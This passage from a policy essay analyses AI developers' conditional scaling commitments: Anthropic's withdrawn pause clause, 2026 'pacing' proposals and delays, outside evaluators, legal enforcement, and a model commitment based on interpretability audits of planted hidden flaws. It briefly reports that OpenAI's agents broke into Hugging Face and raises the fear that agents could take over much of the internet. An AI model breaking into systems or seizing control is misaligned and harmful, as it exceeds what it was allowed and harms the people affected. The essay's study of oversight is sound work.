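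Karnofsky would replace the threat of a pause with specific public goals, because managers dislike the embarrassment of missing them. He doubts that any leading company would stop alone for long, so he thinks it better to admit this and let regulators see they cannot leave safety to the companies.

### The case against

A critic can answer that a condition never excused anything if the company removes it when it might start to constrain the company. For more than two years, Anthropic could tell people who worried about larger models that it had said when it would stop. By early 2026, that point seemed closer. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument, not a pause, but the company's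 leaders thought models might well reach the more demanding levels within two years, and Karnofsky himself called the change urgent.

Karnofsky replies, fairly, that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 because he thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day. As Ayres and Klass say of broken promises generally, a change of mind does not prove that the original promise was insincere. More awkwardly, he says that in 2023 he already believed security against state-backed attackers would be out of reach if very powerful AI came soon, and that he expected companies to "figure something out" in that case. He was not at Anthropic then, so this is not evidence of what its managers intended. But it does mean that one of the people who designed the condition doubted that companies could meet it in the case where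 it mattered most.

I think Karnofsky's argument about incentives is his strongest, and that it counts more against the design of the old policy than against conditional commitments. Anthropic itself judged whether it had to stop. An outside judge would have had much less to lose by finding that a model had crossed the line. His complaint about unreachable targets is harder to answer, because nobody knows whether the interpretability result critics want is reachable.

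The critic's conclusion goes too far in one respect, because the policy made Anthropic take precautions against weapons misuse that it might otherwise have skipped, and a developer's present care reduces its blame. But the stop clause was meant to reassure people about future models. Anybody who tolerated Anthropic's scaling because of the clause got nothing in return once the company withdrew it, and Anthropic can no longer cite the 2023 commitment to defend the models it trains next.

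### Slowing down without a stated result

By the summer of 2026, many employees of leading AI developers wanted a way to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 of them signed a letter in August, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. The letter asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

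The following month, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing does not mean halting training.

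He also explained that he had seen little sense in the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter because he doubted anyone could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

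This argument is good for deception and other behaviour that early models did not show. It is weaker for interpretability, because the models of 2023 were opaque too, and Gao's next goal is still an interpretable equivalent of a 2018 model. Researchers who wanted to understand how language models compute had plenty to study in 2023 and would have welcomed the time.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic had decided that these models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The delay was chiefly meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted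 it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

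None of these steps depends on an interpretability result. The 14-day wait ends on schedule, whatever researchers have learned by then, and the paragraph on pretraining does not define the higher standard. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is close to Hubinger's idea, but Amodei does not say how well developers must be able to look inside a model before they may proceed.

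The pretraining delay is still closer to a conditional commitment than anything else Anthropic has announced since February, because it has a trigger and an activity has stopped. But only Anthropic judges whether the condition has been met, so if training starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company met its standard or lowered it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a blatant pretence.

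The delay may also gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model, which are medians with wide uncertainty. They suggest that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

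| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; of nearly all office work, about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; of nearly all office work, 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longest of these is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies spend on AI research than make progress conditional on proof of safety, because he thinks risk assessment is too immature a science to avoid contested judgements. The same objection applies to making scaling conditional on interpretability progress.

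The announcement provides some evidence against Karnofsky's fear of acting alone, since a company that slowed down did not obviously look foolish. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that, within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a post saying that progress past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards, and that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next model. Six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky had in mind, though, and he had acknowledged that the politics might change.

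### Who can hold a developer to its word

An outside evaluator working inside a company could see whether it had kept to a condition on scaling. In September 2026 Anthropic gave such evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and they have since begun work. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with an employee's access could find out, for example, whether managers had denied the interpretability team computing power.

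In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic will provide much of a check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its permission. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn may also hope to join them, which reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. However, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and published an estimate that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company calling for restraint. So evaluators may well report that Anthropic has broken a condition, but they cannot enforce it.

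California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can enforce these rules by seeking penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

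If a developer wrote an interpretability condition into that framework, California could therefore penalise it for ignoring the condition. But the developer could lawfully delete the condition first, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. Anthropic also says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so the attorney general cannot necessarily enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company that raised $81 billion from its share offering.

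Investors have stronger remedies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed its offering document with the Securities and Exchange Commission by late October. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue over a materially false or misleading statement in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a statement of opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. US law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if suitable warnings accompany them, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

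Statements made after the offering, such as Amodei's November essay, fall under the general rule against securities fraud, which requires investors to show intent or recklessness. If Anthropic had announced a delay it was not making, people who bought shares on the news might have a case. Their case would be much weaker if Anthropic had honestly aimed for an interpretability result and failed. Securities law thus protects investors better against false statements of fact than against missed aims, and it encourages companies to hedge their aims. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by an opaque model.

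Those people would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which Amodei wants to preserve. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. A court might treat a company's disregard for its own published condition as evidence of carelessness. But it would normally consider that evidence only after somebody had suffered harm, which the condition was meant to prevent.

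### A model commitment

A developer that wanted outsiders to rely on its word could extend the minimum terms set out earlier into something like the following.

1. **Trigger:** The commitment applies before any training run that uses more than twice the computing power of the developer's largest so far, and before anyone uses a significantly more capable model, including the developer's own researchers.
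2. **Required result:** As before, auditors with interpretability tools find at least 80 of 100 serious planted flaws and wrongly flag at most 5 of 100 sound versions. They also find at least half of the flaws that equally skilled auditors miss when they see only the outputs.
3. **Judge:** The outside body that plants the flaws has funding that the developer cannot withdraw, runs the test at most twice a year and publishes every score.
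4. **Stop clause:** Without the result, the run does not start and the more capable model stays unused. If the result has not come by 31 December 2027, the developer also restricts its present model to uses that behavioural tests cover well.
5. **Escape clause:** The developer may start the run if a rival that has not signed has already released a more capable model. It must announce that it is going ahead without the required result, and the permission lapses after six months.

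If a developer stops, some of the use of its model may move to rivals who do not sign. Suppose the developer's opaque model brings 10 units of benefit and 14 of harm a year, and a careless rival's brings 10 and 20. Stopping would spare the public a net loss of 4 units, but would cause a net loss of 10 units multiplied by the share of use that moves to the rival. It therefore does more good than harm only if that share is below 40%. Karnofsky and Anthropic are in effect betting that the share would often be higher, and they may be right.

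The escape clause answers this objection, but it has to depend on something public. Companies know little about one another's safeguards, as Karnofsky points out, but anyone can test a released model. In practice, a commitment with this clause would mainly bind the leading signatory, which is in the best position to wait and would lose its lead but remain competitive. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the clause might apply often. A developer that used it would have to announce this, which would make plain that it was falling back on the justification that opaque models are coming anyway.

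It would be better if the rivals signed too. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and other developers are told. They pause related work too, and nobody resumes until adequate precautions are in place. But Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

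A developer could also game the measure. The outside judge prevents it from choosing easy flaws, and the second half of the trigger covers models that become more capable without extra computing power. It is harder to stop a method from passing by luck. A method that finds 75% of flaws on average has about a 15% chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. With two tests a year, it has a 48% chance of passing at least once in two years. Requiring two passes in a row would cut the chance for any given pair of tests to about 2%. Repeat passes would not help if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, and experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggest they may be. The judge would therefore have to keep changing how it plants them.

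The result may also be unattainable. The best tool in *AuditBench*, which was behavioural, succeeded in 58% of attempts. To reach 80%, auditors would have to succeed in more than half of the cases it missed. If nobody achieves the result, the commitment permanently bans larger models, except where the escape clause applies. People who think such models are too dangerous to build without the result will accept that, but a company probably won't, and it may abandon the commitment just when it starts to prevent further scaling.

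The developer would be less likely to abandon an easier target. It could earn a small increase in scale with a modest score and a larger one with a better score, much as Hubinger wanted the standard to rise with capability. But a score that researchers can reach in 2027 would not necessarily make a larger model safe, and the developer should say whether it chose the target because it is reachable or because it would make the model safe. The developer could also accept any other method that detects flaws a model is hiding.

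The developer also needs a way to correct a bad condition without being free to discard an inconvenient one. It could promise to publish any weakening of a condition, with its reasons, at least a year before the change takes effect. Karnofsky began arguing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and Anthropic adopted it in February 2026. If Anthropic had announced the change when he first proposed it, it could still have dropped the old commitment when it did, and everyone relying on that commitment would have had a year's warning.
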